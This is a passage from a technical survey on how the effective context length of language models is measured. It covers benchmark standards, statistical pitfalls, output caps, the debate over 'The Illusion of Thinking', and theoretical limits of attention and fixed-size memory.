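*NOLIMA* (2025) uses the 85% standard. In its needle task, the question and the planted fact share as few words as possible. The planted fact might be that a woman lives beside a famous tower, and the question might be who has been to the city where the tower stands. A model therefore has to connect the two through general knowledge, because it can't rely on repeated words. At 32K tokens, all but two of the models scored half of their base score or less, although their developers claimed that all of them supported at least 128K. GPT-4o was one of the two exceptions, but it fell from 99.3% to 69.7%, which is below the 84.4% it needed to meet the standard.

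These results cover models from 2024 and early 2025, so they don't show how current models would do, but they do show how much a limit depends on the task. GPT-4, which is older than GPT-4o, met RULER's threshold at 64K, and many of RULER's tasks let a model search for a literal match.

The method sets a higher threshold for models with higher base scores. A model that starts at 97% has to stay above 82.5%, while one that starts at 88% only has to stay above 74.8%. In *NOLIMA*, Llama 3.3 70B was more accurate than Claude 3.5 Sonnet at every length, yet its effective length was 2K and Claude's was 4K. A customer who chose by effective length would have picked the less accurate model. Reporting the base score next to the effective length would show why the two measures disagree.

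### Relative loss against the short-input score

Relative loss uses the same comparison but reports the size of the fall instead of a limit:

R(ℓ) = (A(ℓ) − B) ÷ B

The invented model's relative change is −8% at 64K, −22% at 256K and −53% at 1M. A value of zero means that length had no effect.

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) proposed this measure in *100-LongBench* and called it LongScore. They had found two problems with average scores on LongBench, an earlier collection of realistic long-text tasks. First, a LongBench average, like other averages, mainly reflects the most common input lengths. On the Multi-News summarisation task, for example, each model's average was close to its score on texts of up to 4K tokens, which made up the largest share. Second, the average mixes length effects with base ability, meaning how well a model does the task on short texts. On a counting task, Qwen2.5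 7B had a higher average than Llama 3.1 8B because it was better on short texts, although Llama was clearly ahead at 128K and 256K.

To calculate LongScore, Yang and colleagues average a model's scores at 2K, 4K and 6K tokens to get B, then calculate R at each longer length from 8K up. When they applied the measure to four models from RULER, using the 4K score as B, the ranking changed. Llama 3.1 70B had the highest ordinary average, 88.2%, followed by Yi 34B at 86.3%. By average relative change, Yi came first with −7.5% and Llama second with −8.6%.

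Relative loss helps developers judge whether a method of extending the context window works, because they can use it to compare methods tried on different base models. It can mislead someone choosing a model, because the model with the smaller relative loss may be less accurate at every length, as with LWM and Llama 3.1 70B in RULER.

| Model | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K | Relative change, 4K to 128K |
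|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96.5% | 95.8% | 95.4% | 94.8% | 88.4% | 66.6% | −31% |
| LWM 7B | 82.3% | 78.4% | 73.7% | 69.1% | 68.1% | 65.0% | −21% |

LWM lost a smaller share of its score by 128K, but Llama was more accurate at all six lengths, and by more than 25 points at 32K, so a customer with these tasks would have had no reason to prefer LWM. Averaging the relative change over all the longer lengths, as Yang and colleagues do, also favors Llama (−8.6% against −13.9%), so the ranking by relative change depends on which lengths are included.

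Guessing causes a further distortion. On a multiple-choice test with four options, random answers get 25% right. A model that starts at 100% can lose three quarters of its score before it falls to that level, while a model that starts at 50% can lose only half. Weak models may therefore seem to hold up well because their scores have less room to fall.

### A change point in right and wrong answers

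The methods so far depend on a standard that someone chose in advance. A change-point analysis instead looks for the size at which accuracy itself changes most clearly. It assumes that a model has one accuracy, p₁, up to some size c and another, p₂, beyond it. For every possible c, the analyst sets p₁ and p₂ to the observed accuracies on the two sides and calculates how probable the observed answers would then be. The usual form is the log-likelihood:

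LL(c) = Σ [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

In this sum over all items, y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and p is p₁ for items up to size c and p₂ for larger ones. The change point is the value of c that makes the sum largest.

This works well if performance has a step, as it might when a model has a fixed number of places for objects. If performance declines smoothly, the method still returns a split, but not a very meaningful one. With 100 items at each of the five lengths, the best split for the invented model lies between 64K and 256K. A split between 256K and 1M is nearly as good, because the observed answers are only 1.4 times as probable under the first split as under the second. Reporting only the best split would therefore claim more precision than the data support. The remedy is to report the range of splits that fit about equally well and to check whether a smooth curve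 fits better than a step.

Paulsen (2025), in *Context Is What You Need*, defines the maximum effective context window as the largest number of tokens a model can take, for a given type of problem, before its performance begins to degrade measurably. He tested models on short invented statements, each assigning a person a number of coloured objects. The questions ask a model to look up one person's number, add up the objects of one kind, add up all the objects, or find certain people, sort them by name and join their numbers into one string. Paulsen collected over 66,000 answers from 11 models, shuffled the statements each time, and averaged the results in bins of 5,000 tokens for the lookup question and 100 tokens for the others.

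Paulsen reports that a few leading models failed with as little as 100 tokens of input, that most had become much less accurate by 1,000 tokens, and that effective windows fell short of the stated ones by as much as 99%. The abstract of his April 2026 revision contains the same findings. Model rankings also varied by question. OpenAI's o4-mini was among the best at adding up selected items but among the worst at looking up a single one.

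These figures are much lower than those of other studies, largely because of the tasks. One statement takes roughly ten tokens, so an input of 1,000 tokens contains about 100 numbers. A model that fails to add them all up may have read every number correctly but made an arithmetic mistake. Text length and the number of items rise together in this design, so only an experiment that varies them separately can show which causes the errors. The results are good evidence that a stated context window does not predict performance on adding and sorting, but they are not good evidence that models can't read more than a page or two.

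The definition also has a statistical weakness, because whether a fall is measurable depends on the number of test items. A fall from 96% to 94% is too small to detect with 100 items per bin but easy to detect with 10,000, so a test with more items would give the same model a shorter effective window. Stating the smallest fall that matters to users would avoid this.

### A fitted success curve

The last method fits a smooth curve to the answers and solves it for the size at which the success rate reaches a chosen value. A common choice is the logistic curve, which runs from near 1 to near 0 in an S shape:

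P(ℓ) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − b log₂ ℓ))

P(ℓ) is the probability of a right answer at length ℓ, b determines how steeply it falls with each doubling, and a shifts the whole curve towards longer or shorter inputs. Solving for the length ℓ_p at which the success rate is p gives

log₂ ℓ_p = (a − ln(p ÷ (1 − p))) ÷ b

At a success rate of 50% the logarithm is zero, so the formula reduces to a ÷ b.

For the invented model, with lengths in thousands of tokens, the best fit has a = 4.68 and b = 0.473, which puts the 50% point at about 950K tokens. A straight line on a log scale between the results at 256K and 1M puts it at about 810K. The score falls 30 points between those two lengths and reaches 50% after falling 25, so the crossing is at 256K × 4^(25/30). The fitted estimate is higher because the curve has to follow one shape at all lengths and overestimates the accuracy at 1M by about 4 points.

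A fitted curve uses all the results, so one unlucky bin affects it less than it would affect a threshold. It can also give a limit between the tested sizes. But the chosen shape may be wrong, and the curve readily gives figures beyond the longest test, where no data support them. The success rate used to define the limit matters even more than the shape. At 50%, half of the answers are wrong, which few customers would accept. Solving the same curve for 90% gives 38K tokens, 1/25 of the limit at 50%.

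The table shows how far apart the limits for the invented model are, both in tokens and as utilisation of its 1,024K window.

| Standard | Limit | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 90% success, fitted curve | 38K | 0.04 |
| 85% accuracy, longest tested length | 64K | 0.06 |
| 75% of the score at 4K, longest tested length | 256K | 0.25 |
| Change point | between 64K and 256K | 0.06 to 0.25 |
| 50% success, interpolated | 810K | 0.79 |
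| 50% success, fitted curve | 950K | 0.93 |

Based on these results, a developer could advertise an effective context window of 950K tokens and a critic could put it at 38K, and neither would be wrong. Anyone reporting an effective length therefore has to state the task, the standard and the lengths tested. The same applies to limits on other loads, such as the counting capacity and instruction capacity in a later section, which are derived from change points or fitted curves.

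### Sampling error in small bins

Every bin score is an estimate from a limited number of items. An approximate 95% interval for an accuracy A measured on n independent items is

A ± 1.96 × √(A(1 − A) ÷ n)

If a model scores 90% on 100 items, the 95% margin of error is about 6 points either way, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 96%. The margin shrinks only with the square root of the number of items, so reducing it to 2 points takes about 860 items, and reducing it to 1 point takes about 3,500. Long inputs are expensive to run, so the bins of most interest, those with the longest inputs, often have the fewest items.

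*Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) tests a system in which agents pass parts of a long text to other agents, and reports results in 13 input-length bins of only 14 to 16 items each. The score at 1M tokens was 53.3%, with a 95% interval from 26.7% to 80.0%, which is compatible with both a serious failure and fairly good performance. The score was higher at 262K than at 131K, which could easily happen by chance with so few items. The paper therefore presents its bin scores as trends rather than precise values.

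Sampling error can shift a reported limit by a whole step between tested lengths. Suppose a model's true accuracy at 64K is 88%, the threshold is 85% and the test has 100 items. The model will score below the threshold in about one test out of seven. If the next shorter length tested is 16K, the reported limit falls to a quarter of the correct value. RULER has 6,500 items per length across its tasks, which reduces the error to just under 1 point, but that is still more than the 0.2 points by which GradientAI's model missed the threshold at 32K.

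Asking the same questions at every length keeps differences in difficulty between question sets from affecting the comparison. A cautious analyst can also require the lower end of the confidence interval to exceed the threshold. With 100 items, a score of 90% would then fail an 85% threshold, because the interval extends down to 84%.

### Scoring rules that make a gradual fall look abrupt

A limit divides inputs into those that pass and those that fail, even if performance hardly changes at the boundary. The invented model loses 6 points between 16K and 64K and 13 points between 64K and 256K. Only the second drop takes it below the 85% threshold, so a reader who sees only the limit may think the model suddenly breaks down above 64K.

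How individual answers are scored can have a similar effect. Suppose an item requires 20 facts from a document and earns credit only if all 20 are right. If errors are independent, the chance of earning credit is the accuracy per fact raised to the 20th power.

| Accuracy per fact | Share of answers with all 20 facts right |
|---|---|
| 99% | 82% |
| 97% | 54% |
| 93% | 23% |
| 85% | 4% |

A 14-point fall in accuracy per fact produces a 78-point fall in the score. Both columns are correct, but the right-hand column is the one that matters if a single error makes the answer useless, as in a list of drug interactions. Its steep fall does not mean that the model's ability to find facts has collapsed.

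Partial credit makes scores fall more gradually. In the benchmark used by *Recursive Agent Harnesses*, a numerical answer that is off by one earns 0.75 points, and one off by two earns 0.75², or about 0.56. The system scored 69% on numerical questions and over 86% on three other types, a gap the paper attributes to small counting errors under this rule. The same errors would have lowered the score further if only exact answers had counted. Publishing both exact and partial scores would let readers see whether a sharp fall comes from the model or from the scoring.

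### Longer items that are also harder

In many benchmarks built from real documents, longer texts come with harder questions. A question about a short letter may depend on one sentence, while a question about an annual report may require several tables. Splitting the results of such a benchmark by length therefore mixes the effect of length with the effect of question difficulty.

Suppose a model gets 95% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones right at every length. If hard questions make up 10% of the short items and 70% of the long ones, its accuracy is 91.5% on short items and 70.5% on long ones. Length then appears to lower accuracy by 21 points, although it has no effect. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* reports that GPT-5's scores dipped at 262K and at 1M tokens, and attributes the dips to the many numerical questions in those two bins.

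Controlled tests avoid this by keeping the question and its evidence the same and changing only the surrounding text. Yang and colleagues take an article with a question about it and add similar articles until the input reaches the chosen length. They also remove questions that a model can answer without seeing any article, since answering correctly from memory would make the model seem better at reading long inputs than it is.

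Even a controlled test of input length can unintentionally make the task harder in other ways. In one of RULER's word-counting tasks, the number of common words stays fixed while the number of uncommon ones grows with the input, so a longer list contains more candidates to rule out. Adding similar articles also adds competing text, which may mislead a model more than the same amount of neutral filler. Such tests can still be realistic, but their results reflect the combined effect of length and competing content.

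### Output caps and the dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

A model may also fail a large item because it reaches the output cap, the maximum number of tokens it may write per answer, before it finishes. Most test software has such a cap, and the tester can set it well below the model's own output limit. Larger problems often need longer answers, so a cap that is harmless in the small bins can cut off most answers in the large ones.

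Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured the effect on GSM8K, a test of 1,319 school mathematics problems. He changed only the cap, keeping the model (Qwen3-8B), the questions and the scoring the same.

| Output cap (tokens) | Accuracy | Answers cut off by the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08% | 100.0% |
| 128 | 4.85% | 99.1% |
| 256 | 51.55% | 59.2% |
| 512 | 92.04% | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 93.18% | 0.2% |

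The last column shows that an evaluator who used a cap of 256 tokens would have been wrong to conclude that the model could solve only half of the problems. Verma recommends raising the cap until almost no answers reach it and the score stops improving, and reporting the share of answers cut off alongside the accuracy. Models that write out their reasoning need an even higher cap. With its reasoning mode on and a total cap of 256 tokens, the same model used all the tokens on reasoning, never reached the answer section, and scored 8.4%.

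A public dispute in 2025 centred on output length. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models puzzles whose size could be set exactly. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of N disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move the largest disk, the player must first move the N − 1 disks above it out of the way and then move them back on top, so the minimum number of moves is M(N) = 2 × M(N − 1) + 1 = 2^N − 1. The models had to write down every move. Their accuracy was high for small stacks but fell to zero beyond a certain size, and they wrote less reasoning on the hardest puzzles even with plenty of their token allowance left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models' reasoning ability had a fundamental limit.

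*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply by Alex Lawsen that listed the AI model Claude Opus as a co-author, argued that the test confused reasoning with writing out a long answer. Complete solutions for large stacks exceeded the models' output limits, but the models did well when they could instead write a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. The reply also showed that some instances of another puzzle in the study, about ferrying groups across a river, have no solution, so every model was bound to score zero on them.

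The arithmetic supports part of each side's case. The table assumes that each move takes ten tokens to write, that a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, and that errors are independent.

| Disks | Moves (2^N − 1) | Tokens for the full list | Chance of a list without errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
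| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically 0% |

Apple's study allowed up to 64,000 tokens per answer. A full list of moves for 15 disks would not have fitted, so a score of zero there is not evidence about reasoning. But the list for 10 disks would have used only about a sixth of the allowance, and the models failed on that too. Shojaee and colleagues reported that one of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, often made its first mistake around move 100 of the 1,023. An output cap can't explain an error that early.

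Accumulated small errors better explain the drop in score. A first mistake around move 100 implies an error rate of about 1% per move, and at that rate a model would almost never produce a flawless list of 1,023 moves. The score would fall to zero as stacks grew even if the model were equally reliable at every move, so the drop alone does not show that reasoning breaks down at a particular size. The decline in written reasoning on the hardest puzzles is separate evidence, which neither the cap nor a constant error rate explains.

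The program test shows that the models had learned the method, as expected for a standard textbook exercise, but not that they could carry out a thousand steps in a row without a mistake. A company that needs the steps themselves, such as a long sequence of ledger entries, should test that directly, with an output limit high enough for the full answer and a separate count of errors per step.

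## Theory: why failure can begin before the limit

Test results can show that a model gets worse as its inputs grow, but they rarely show why. Mathematical work on language models offers several reasons. Attention divides a fixed total weight among more and more tokens, training texts contain few examples of the longest distances between tokens, and some models must fit their entire input into a memory of fixed size. Each result depends on simplifying assumptions, which determine how well it applies to a real product.

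### Attention as a share of a fixed total

The function that turns attention scores into weights is softmax. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of them all. If the token with the evidence has the score s*, and the other tokens have scores s_j, the evidence receives the share

a* = e^(s*) ÷ (e^(s*) + Σ e^(s_j))

where Σ adds up the terms for all the other tokens. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, uses this formula to separate two things that can lower the share: the number of other tokens, and how strongly they compete with the evidence.

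Suppose the evidence has a score of 10 and every other token has a score of 0. The evidence then contributes e^10, or about 22,026, to the sum, and each other token contributes 1. If one of those other tokens had a score of 9.5 instead, it would contribute about 13,360.

| Tokens in the input | Rivals with a score of 9.5 | Share of attention on the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | none | 96% |
| 32,000 | none | 41% |
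| 1,000,000 | none | 2% |
| 1,000 | three | 35% |

Three near matches for the target token in a 1,000-token input interfere with this attention step more than 31,000 additional irrelevant tokens do. A short input with several drafts of the same clause can therefore be harder for this step than a much longer input with a single draft.

The formula does not show how small the share can get before the answer is wrong. In one small model, Liu found that the evidence's share of attention could fall to about 35% before performance dropped much. Every layer of a transformer also has many attention heads, each with its own scores. If one head gives the evidence too little attention, another may still pass it on.

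### Dispersion in long inputs

The scores in the example stay the same as the input grows. A model could avoid the decline by giving the evidence a higher score in longer inputs, but only up to a point. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that attention must eventually spread out, or disperse, if the scores stay within fixed bounds. Let δ be the difference between the highest and lowest possible scores. In an input of n tokens, no token can then receive a share larger than

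e^δ ÷ n

The proof uses the best case for one token, where it has the highest possible score and all the others have the lowest. With δ = 10, that token's share is at most 2.2% at a million tokens, which matches the table.

Veličković and colleagues then showed that the scores in a standard transformer have such bounds. The vocabulary is finite and each layer is a continuous function, so the vectors inside the model stay within a limited region however long the input is. Every head that attends to the whole input must therefore disperse its attention once the input is long enough.

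That length may be far beyond any input people use. Veličković and colleagues measured the spread of scores in two of Google's small Gemma models as they read a code file of about 4,000 tokens. The average spread in the 2B model was 5.69, and a head with that spread can give one token at most about 7% of its attention in a file of this size. But at the 2B model's widest spread, 14.78, the formula sets no effective limit until the input reaches about 2.6 million tokens. At the 7B model's widest spread, 32.74, that length is about 170 trillion tokens, so the theorem still applies to that head but is of almost no practical use to a user.

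Veličković and colleagues also trained a model with a single attention head to find the largest item in a set. The training sets had at most 16 items. The model's accuracy was 98.6% on sets of 16 items, 89.7% on 128, 53.8% on 1,024 and 12.4% on 16,384. Accuracy fell gradually, starting as soon as the sets were larger than those in training.

One remedy is to sharpen attention by lowering its temperature, the number by which softmax divides every score. Veličković and colleagues adjusted the temperature according to how spread out the attention was, which improved accuracy at most of the larger sizes, but never by more than 4 points. Sharpening helps less when the wrong item already has the highest score, because it then moves attention towards that item. Using the method during training as well improved a Gemma model's results on nearly all of 30 algorithmic tasks.

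The theorem does not apply to designs that weight tokens without making the weights add up to 1, restrict a head to nearby tokens, or make a head choose a single token. Each of these designs has drawbacks. Without a fixed total, a model has more trouble ranking tokens against each other, and models whose heads must choose a single token are hard to train at scale.

### The lead that evidence needs over distractors

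In the worked example, all the irrelevant tokens have the same score. Real scores vary, and the more distractors there are, the higher their top score is likely to be. Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, calculated how this affects accuracy. They treat the scores of N distractors as independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The evidence has a score of at most γ, and the model can answer reliably only if the evidence keeps at least a certain share of the attention.

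If that share is one half and the model never guesses correctly, their result simplifies to

accuracy ≤ Φ(γ ÷ σ)^N

where Φ(γ ÷ σ) is the probability that one distractor scores below γ. The right-hand side is the probability that all N of them do.

Suppose this maximum is 90% with 1,000 distractors. With 10,000 it is 0.9^10, or about 35%, and with 100,000 it is 0.9^100, or about 0.003%. So a lead that is large enough for one input can be far too small for a longer one.

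For the evidence to have a 90% chance of outscoring every distractor, it must score about 3.7 standard deviations above the average distractor when there are 1,000 of them, and about 5.2 when there are a million. That thousandfold increase in distractors requires a lead only about 40% larger, because the necessary lead grows roughly as σ√(2 ln N), where σ is the standard deviation of the distractors' scores, N is the number of distractors and ln is the natural logarithm. A model that learns to separate evidence from distractors somewhat better could therefore handle far longer inputs.

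N is the number of effective distractors, those with a realistic chance of scoring close to the evidence. A novel with a password inserted in it may contain hardly any, while an archive of near-identical invoices may contain thousands. Users cannot determine N by looking at a document, so they cannot convert the bound into a number of tokens. The assumption that scores are independent also fits poorly when passages repeat or resemble each other.

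Ghaffari and colleagues tested the prediction by asking GPT-4o to find one fact among sentences from a novel, with several decoy facts mixed in. It was right in 10 of 10 trials with 100 surrounding sentences, and in 8 of 10 at each of 300, 500 and 1,000. All the wrong answers were decoys, as the theory suggests. But accuracy levelled off at 80% instead of falling further towards chance. The samples were also small, and 8 out of 10 is compatible with a true accuracy from about 44% to 97%.

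*Beyond Multiplicity Correction* (Park, 2026) covers distractors that come in groups of near-copies, such as successive versions of a report. Adding another copy always takes attention away from the evidence. If the number of distractors is fixed, however, making them more alike leaves more attention on the evidence on average, because similar scores give fewer independent chances of an extreme score. A warning against "redundant text" should therefore distinguish between adding text and making the existing text more similar.

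One possible correction divides each passage's weight by the number of copies in its group. Park proved that the evidence then needs a lead of about √(2 ln M) standard deviations, where M is the number of groups. This is an improvement when each group has many copies, but no choice of temperature can lower the requirement further, even one made after seeing all the scores. A single copy with an unusually high score can still dominate its group.

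Averaging the scores within each group before applying softmax removes most of that variation. It multiplies the necessary lead by √ρ, where ρ is the correlation between scores in the same group, so a correlation of 0.64 reduces it by a fifth. The method requires knowing which passages belong together, and it can hurt when the evidence itself is in a group, because averaging can discard useful information from several matching passages.

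### Scaling attention with input length

Another remedy is to multiply all the scores by a factor that grows with the length of the input. If the factor is proportional to the logarithm of the length, it doubles between 1,000 and 1 million tokens. In the worked example, this would raise the evidence's score at 1 million tokens from 10 to 20, and its share from 2% to 99.8%.

*Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) explains why a logarithm is a natural choice. Multiplying a score s by γ ln n turns e^s into n^(γs), where γ is now a constant that sets the strength of the scaling. A lead in the score then becomes a power of n, which can grow as fast as the number of competing terms in the sum, n.

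Chen and colleagues analysed a simplified attention layer in which every pair of tokens is about equally similar. If the factor that multiplies the attention scores is too small, each token attends almost evenly to all the others, and the layer pulls their vectors towards a single direction, which makes them hard to tell apart. If the factor is too large, each token attends only to itself and the layer passes no information between tokens. The layer behaves usefully between these extremes, when the factor is of the order of ln n, where n is the number of tokens. They list Qwen, SSMax and SWAN-GPT as methods that use a logarithmic factor, and YaRN as one that uses the square of a logarithmic factor.

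Other assumptions give different critical factors. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (Bruno, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which has four of the same authors, treats the tokens' vectors as random points on a sphere in d dimensions. The factor is then n^(2/(d−1)), because it depends on how many points happen to fall close to the query vector they are compared with. If the scores are instead independent draws from a normal distribution, the factor is √(ln n).

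| Assumption about competing scores | Critical factor | Increase from 1,000 to 1M tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens about equally similar | ln n | 2 times |
| Independent normal scores | √(ln n) | 1.4 times |
| Random points on a sphere, with d = 11 | n^(2/(d−1)) | 4 times |

Bruno and colleagues conclude that these results are compatible, because the right factor depends on the geometry of the competing scores. A developer therefore can't be certain that a single formula will suit contracts, code and conversations.

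Scaling also can't correct the ranking when a misleading passage scores higher than the evidence. Suppose one such passage scores 10.5 and the evidence still scores 10. At 1,000 tokens without scaling, the evidence gets 37% of the attention. At a million tokens with logarithmic scaling, it gets 27%, because the scaling factor has doubled the gap between the two scores. Scaling mainly counteracts the effect of many weak distractors, and can increase the effect of a strong one.

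### Distances that training rarely covers

A model also has to learn how to use information from far away. A text of L tokens has L − i pairs of tokens that are i places apart. A text of 2,048 tokens therefore has 2,047 pairs of neighbours, but only one pair at the maximum distance of 2,047. Even if every training text filled the window, only 25% of all pairs would be more than half the window apart, and about 6% would be more than three quarters of it apart.

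Most training texts are shorter than the context window. A text of 10,000 tokens gives a model no training on distances between tokens greater than 10,000, however large the window. In *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?*, An, Zhang and colleagues (2024) counted how often each distance occurs in SlimPajama, a widely used collection of training text, with a window of 2,048 tokens. Distances in the upper half of the range made up less than 20% of the total, and those in the top quarter less than 5%.

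An and colleagues trained two models with 1.3 billion parameters from scratch, one with a 2K window and one with a 4K window. During training they repeatedly measured the longest input in which each model could find at least two of four planted numbers. The 4K model reached 1,400 tokens after reading 400 billion tokens of text, while the 2K model needed about a trillion. By the time each model could handle 1,280 tokens, it had encountered that distance about 100 billion times. Exposure to a distance was a better predictor than window size of whether a model could use that distance. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from two small models.

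*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) sets out the same argument formally. It uses the probability that a position contributes to the training signal to bound how much training can change the model's attention to that position. If that probability is close to zero, the model learns little about the position. How far this applies in practice depends on how much learning carries over from common distances to rare ones. Models that encode position by rotation use the same parameters at every distance, so some learning may well carry over.

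Stronger evidence comes from STRING, a method An and colleagues developed that changes a trained model's position numbers without changing its parameters. It discards the largest distances and reuses smaller, well-trained ones in their place. In a nine-token example, the distances from the last token to each token in turn change from

8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0

to

5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 2, 1, 0.

A further step adds a small constant to the reused numbers, so that the model can still tell distant tokens from neighbouring ones. Across seven open models, STRING raised scores on the four-number task by an average of 18 points. It also improved Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2 72B by more than 10 points on RULER and another long-text benchmark. Since the parameters stayed the same, the original position numbers must have kept these models from using distant text as well as they could. The models are from 2024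 or earlier, so the results don't show how large this gap is in newer models trained on more long texts.

Position-scaling methods address the related problem of distances longer than any in a model's training. The simplest, position interpolation, compresses all distances into the range used in training. If a model trained on 4,096 tokens receives 32,768, the method divides every distance by 8, so two tokens 32,000 places apart are treated as 4,000 apart. Neighbouring tokens are then only an eighth of a place apart, which makes local word order harder to distinguish. YaRN reduces this side effect by compressing the slow-rotating parts of each vector, which distinguish distant tokens, and leaving the fast-rotating parts, which distinguish neighbours, mostly unchanged.

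Compression maps large distances into the range the model was trained on, but the largest ones still fall in the part of that range that appeared least often in training. Developers therefore usually train a model further on long texts after extending its window. An and colleagues point out that even this may not be enough, since Llama 3.1 70B had an effective length of 64K on RULER, half its window, despite a rescaled position encoding and ample long training data.

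### Memories and vectors of fixed size

A recurrent model's fixed memory limits how many different texts it can repeat correctly. A memory of b bits can be in 2^b different states. If the model has to repeat a text after reading it, it can use only its final state, so it can produce at most 2^b different texts. With two bits, there are four states but eight possible strings of three zeros and ones, so the model must get at least four of them wrong.

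Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, state this as a theorem. With a vocabulary of D tokens, there are D^L possible strings of L tokens. If all are equally likely, then

share of strings copied correctly ≤ 2^b ÷ D^L

A model with a memory of 1,000 32-bit numbers can store 32,000 bits. A random token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 15.6 bits, so the memory has room for about 2,050 of them. The limit for exact copies is sharp. At 2,060 tokens, the model would be about 156 bits short, and each missing bit halves the largest share of strings it could copy exactly, so it could copy practically none of them.

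The theorem holds for every recurrent model, however well trained, but only for this task. Ordinary prose is far more predictable than random tokens, so it takes fewer bits to store. Many questions also require only a small part of a text. If a user asks for a contract's delivery date before supplying the contract, a recurrent model can keep the date and discard the rest. If the question comes after the contract, the model can answer only if it has already kept the date.

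A transformer stores more vectors as the text gets longer, so the counting argument doesn't limit it in the same way. Jelassi and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can copy very long strings by repeatedly finding where the last few tokens it wrote occur in the input and writing the token that comes next. The method can fail when the same short sequence occurs twice. In a random string of 1,000 letters from a 26-letter alphabet, the chance of such a repeat is at most 8.4% for sequences of five letters and about 1 in 200,000 for sequences of eight. Real documents repeat phrases much more often, so the method can fail even on texts of moderate length.

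In experiments, recurrent models failed long before they reached the limit given by the counting argument. Jelassi and colleagues trained models to copy strings of up to 50 tokens, then tested them on strings of up to 1,000. The recurrent models' accuracy dropped to zero almost as soon as the strings became longer than those in training, while the transformers' accuracy declined much more slowly. Storing a string of 1,000 letters takes only about 4,700 bits, or about 150 32-bit numbers, which is little for models with tens of millions of parameters or more. The recurrent models more likely failed because they had not learned in training to use their memory for longer strings.

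Search systems that represent each document as one vector have a different limit. They also turn the query into a vector, and return the documents whose vectors score highest against it. Weller and colleagues argued in 2025 that vectors of a fixed dimension can't produce every possible combination of search results. For example, if each vector has only one number, the documents lie along a line and a query can only favour one end or the other. With three documents, no query can rank the two outer ones above the middle one.

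More numbers per vector allow more combinations, but never all of them in a large enough collection. Radon's theorem, a standard result in geometry, implies that among any d + 2 documents with vectors of d numbers, there is at least one combination that no query can rank above all the other documents. With 1,024 numbers per vector, 1,026 documents are enough for this to happen. That combination might contain hundreds of documents, and users may never need it. With unlimited precision, four numbers per vector would be enough for queries to return every possible pair of documents from a collection of any size. How many useful combinations a real system misses therefore depends on its training and numerical precision as well as on how many numbers each vector has.

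### When errors rise gradually and when suddenly

An associative memory stores pairs, such as names and telephone numbers. It returns the second item of a pair when given the first, called the key. Some designs add all the pairs together in one fixed-size block of numbers, and some recurrent language models store what they have read in essentially the same way. Each retrieval from such a memory returns the right item mixed with traces of the others.

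Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometry-Based Capacity Theory for Finite-Feature Associative Memory*, derived a formula for the quality of retrieval. Quality here is the cosine similarity between the retrieved vector and the correct one, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. For N pairs in a memory with R features (the dimension of the vectors that represent the keys), it is approximately

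C ≈ 1 ÷ √(1 + (N − 1) ÷ R + Σ K²)

where Σ K² adds up the squared similarities between the item's key and all the other keys. The table applies the formula to a memory with 1,000 features.

| Pairs stored | No similar keys | Ten other keys with a similarity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| 500 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| 5,000 | 0.41 | 0.34 |

Quality falls smoothly as the memory fills, with no sudden breakdown. A larger memory reduces the first source of error but not the second. With ten similar keys, quality can't exceed about 0.53 however large R is, and the only remedy is to make the keys more distinct. The formula assumes that the stored values are unrelated and that the query matches a stored key exactly. Zhang and colleagues give a modified version for related values.

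The same kind of memory can fail abruptly under a different scoring rule. Under a winner-take-all rule, for example, software compares the retrieved vector with every stored value and selects the closest. As noise blurs the vector, the selection may stay correct at first, because the vector can still be closer to the right value than to any other, but it starts to fail once the noise is large enough. Zhang and colleagues cite other analyses that found sharp limits on the number of stored items under such rules.

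Park's results on attention are also all-or-nothing. As the number of dimensions goes to infinity, the evidence receives practically all the attention if its lead is above the threshold and practically none if it is below. Real models have a finite number of dimensions, so the change is spread over a range of leads. A product may therefore fail gradually even though the theory has a sharp threshold. Its answers may also fail suddenly when the decline inside the model is gradual.

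How a memory uses its space can matter as much as how large it is. In *Learning with Holographic Reduced Representations*, Ganesan, Gao and colleagues (2021) studied a method that combines many pairs of vectors into a single vector of the same length. With the usual way of choosing the vectors, they found it hard to store more than ten pairs. After they adjusted the vectors to keep numerical errors from building up, a vector of 256 numbers could hold 1,024 pairs, and they could still tell clearly whether a given pair was among them. The original theory predicted that capacity would grow in proportion to the vector's length, but this was true only after the correction. An estimate based on size alone would have overstated the uncorrected method's capacity about a hundredfold.

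### Single-pass limits and ways around them

Most of these results concern one attention step or one pass through an idealised model. In use, a language model makes a new pass for every token it writes, and it can write down intermediate results for later passes to use. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) calculated how much difference this can make for questions that chain together facts the model learned in training, rather than facts in its input, such as "Who is the mother of the wife of x?"

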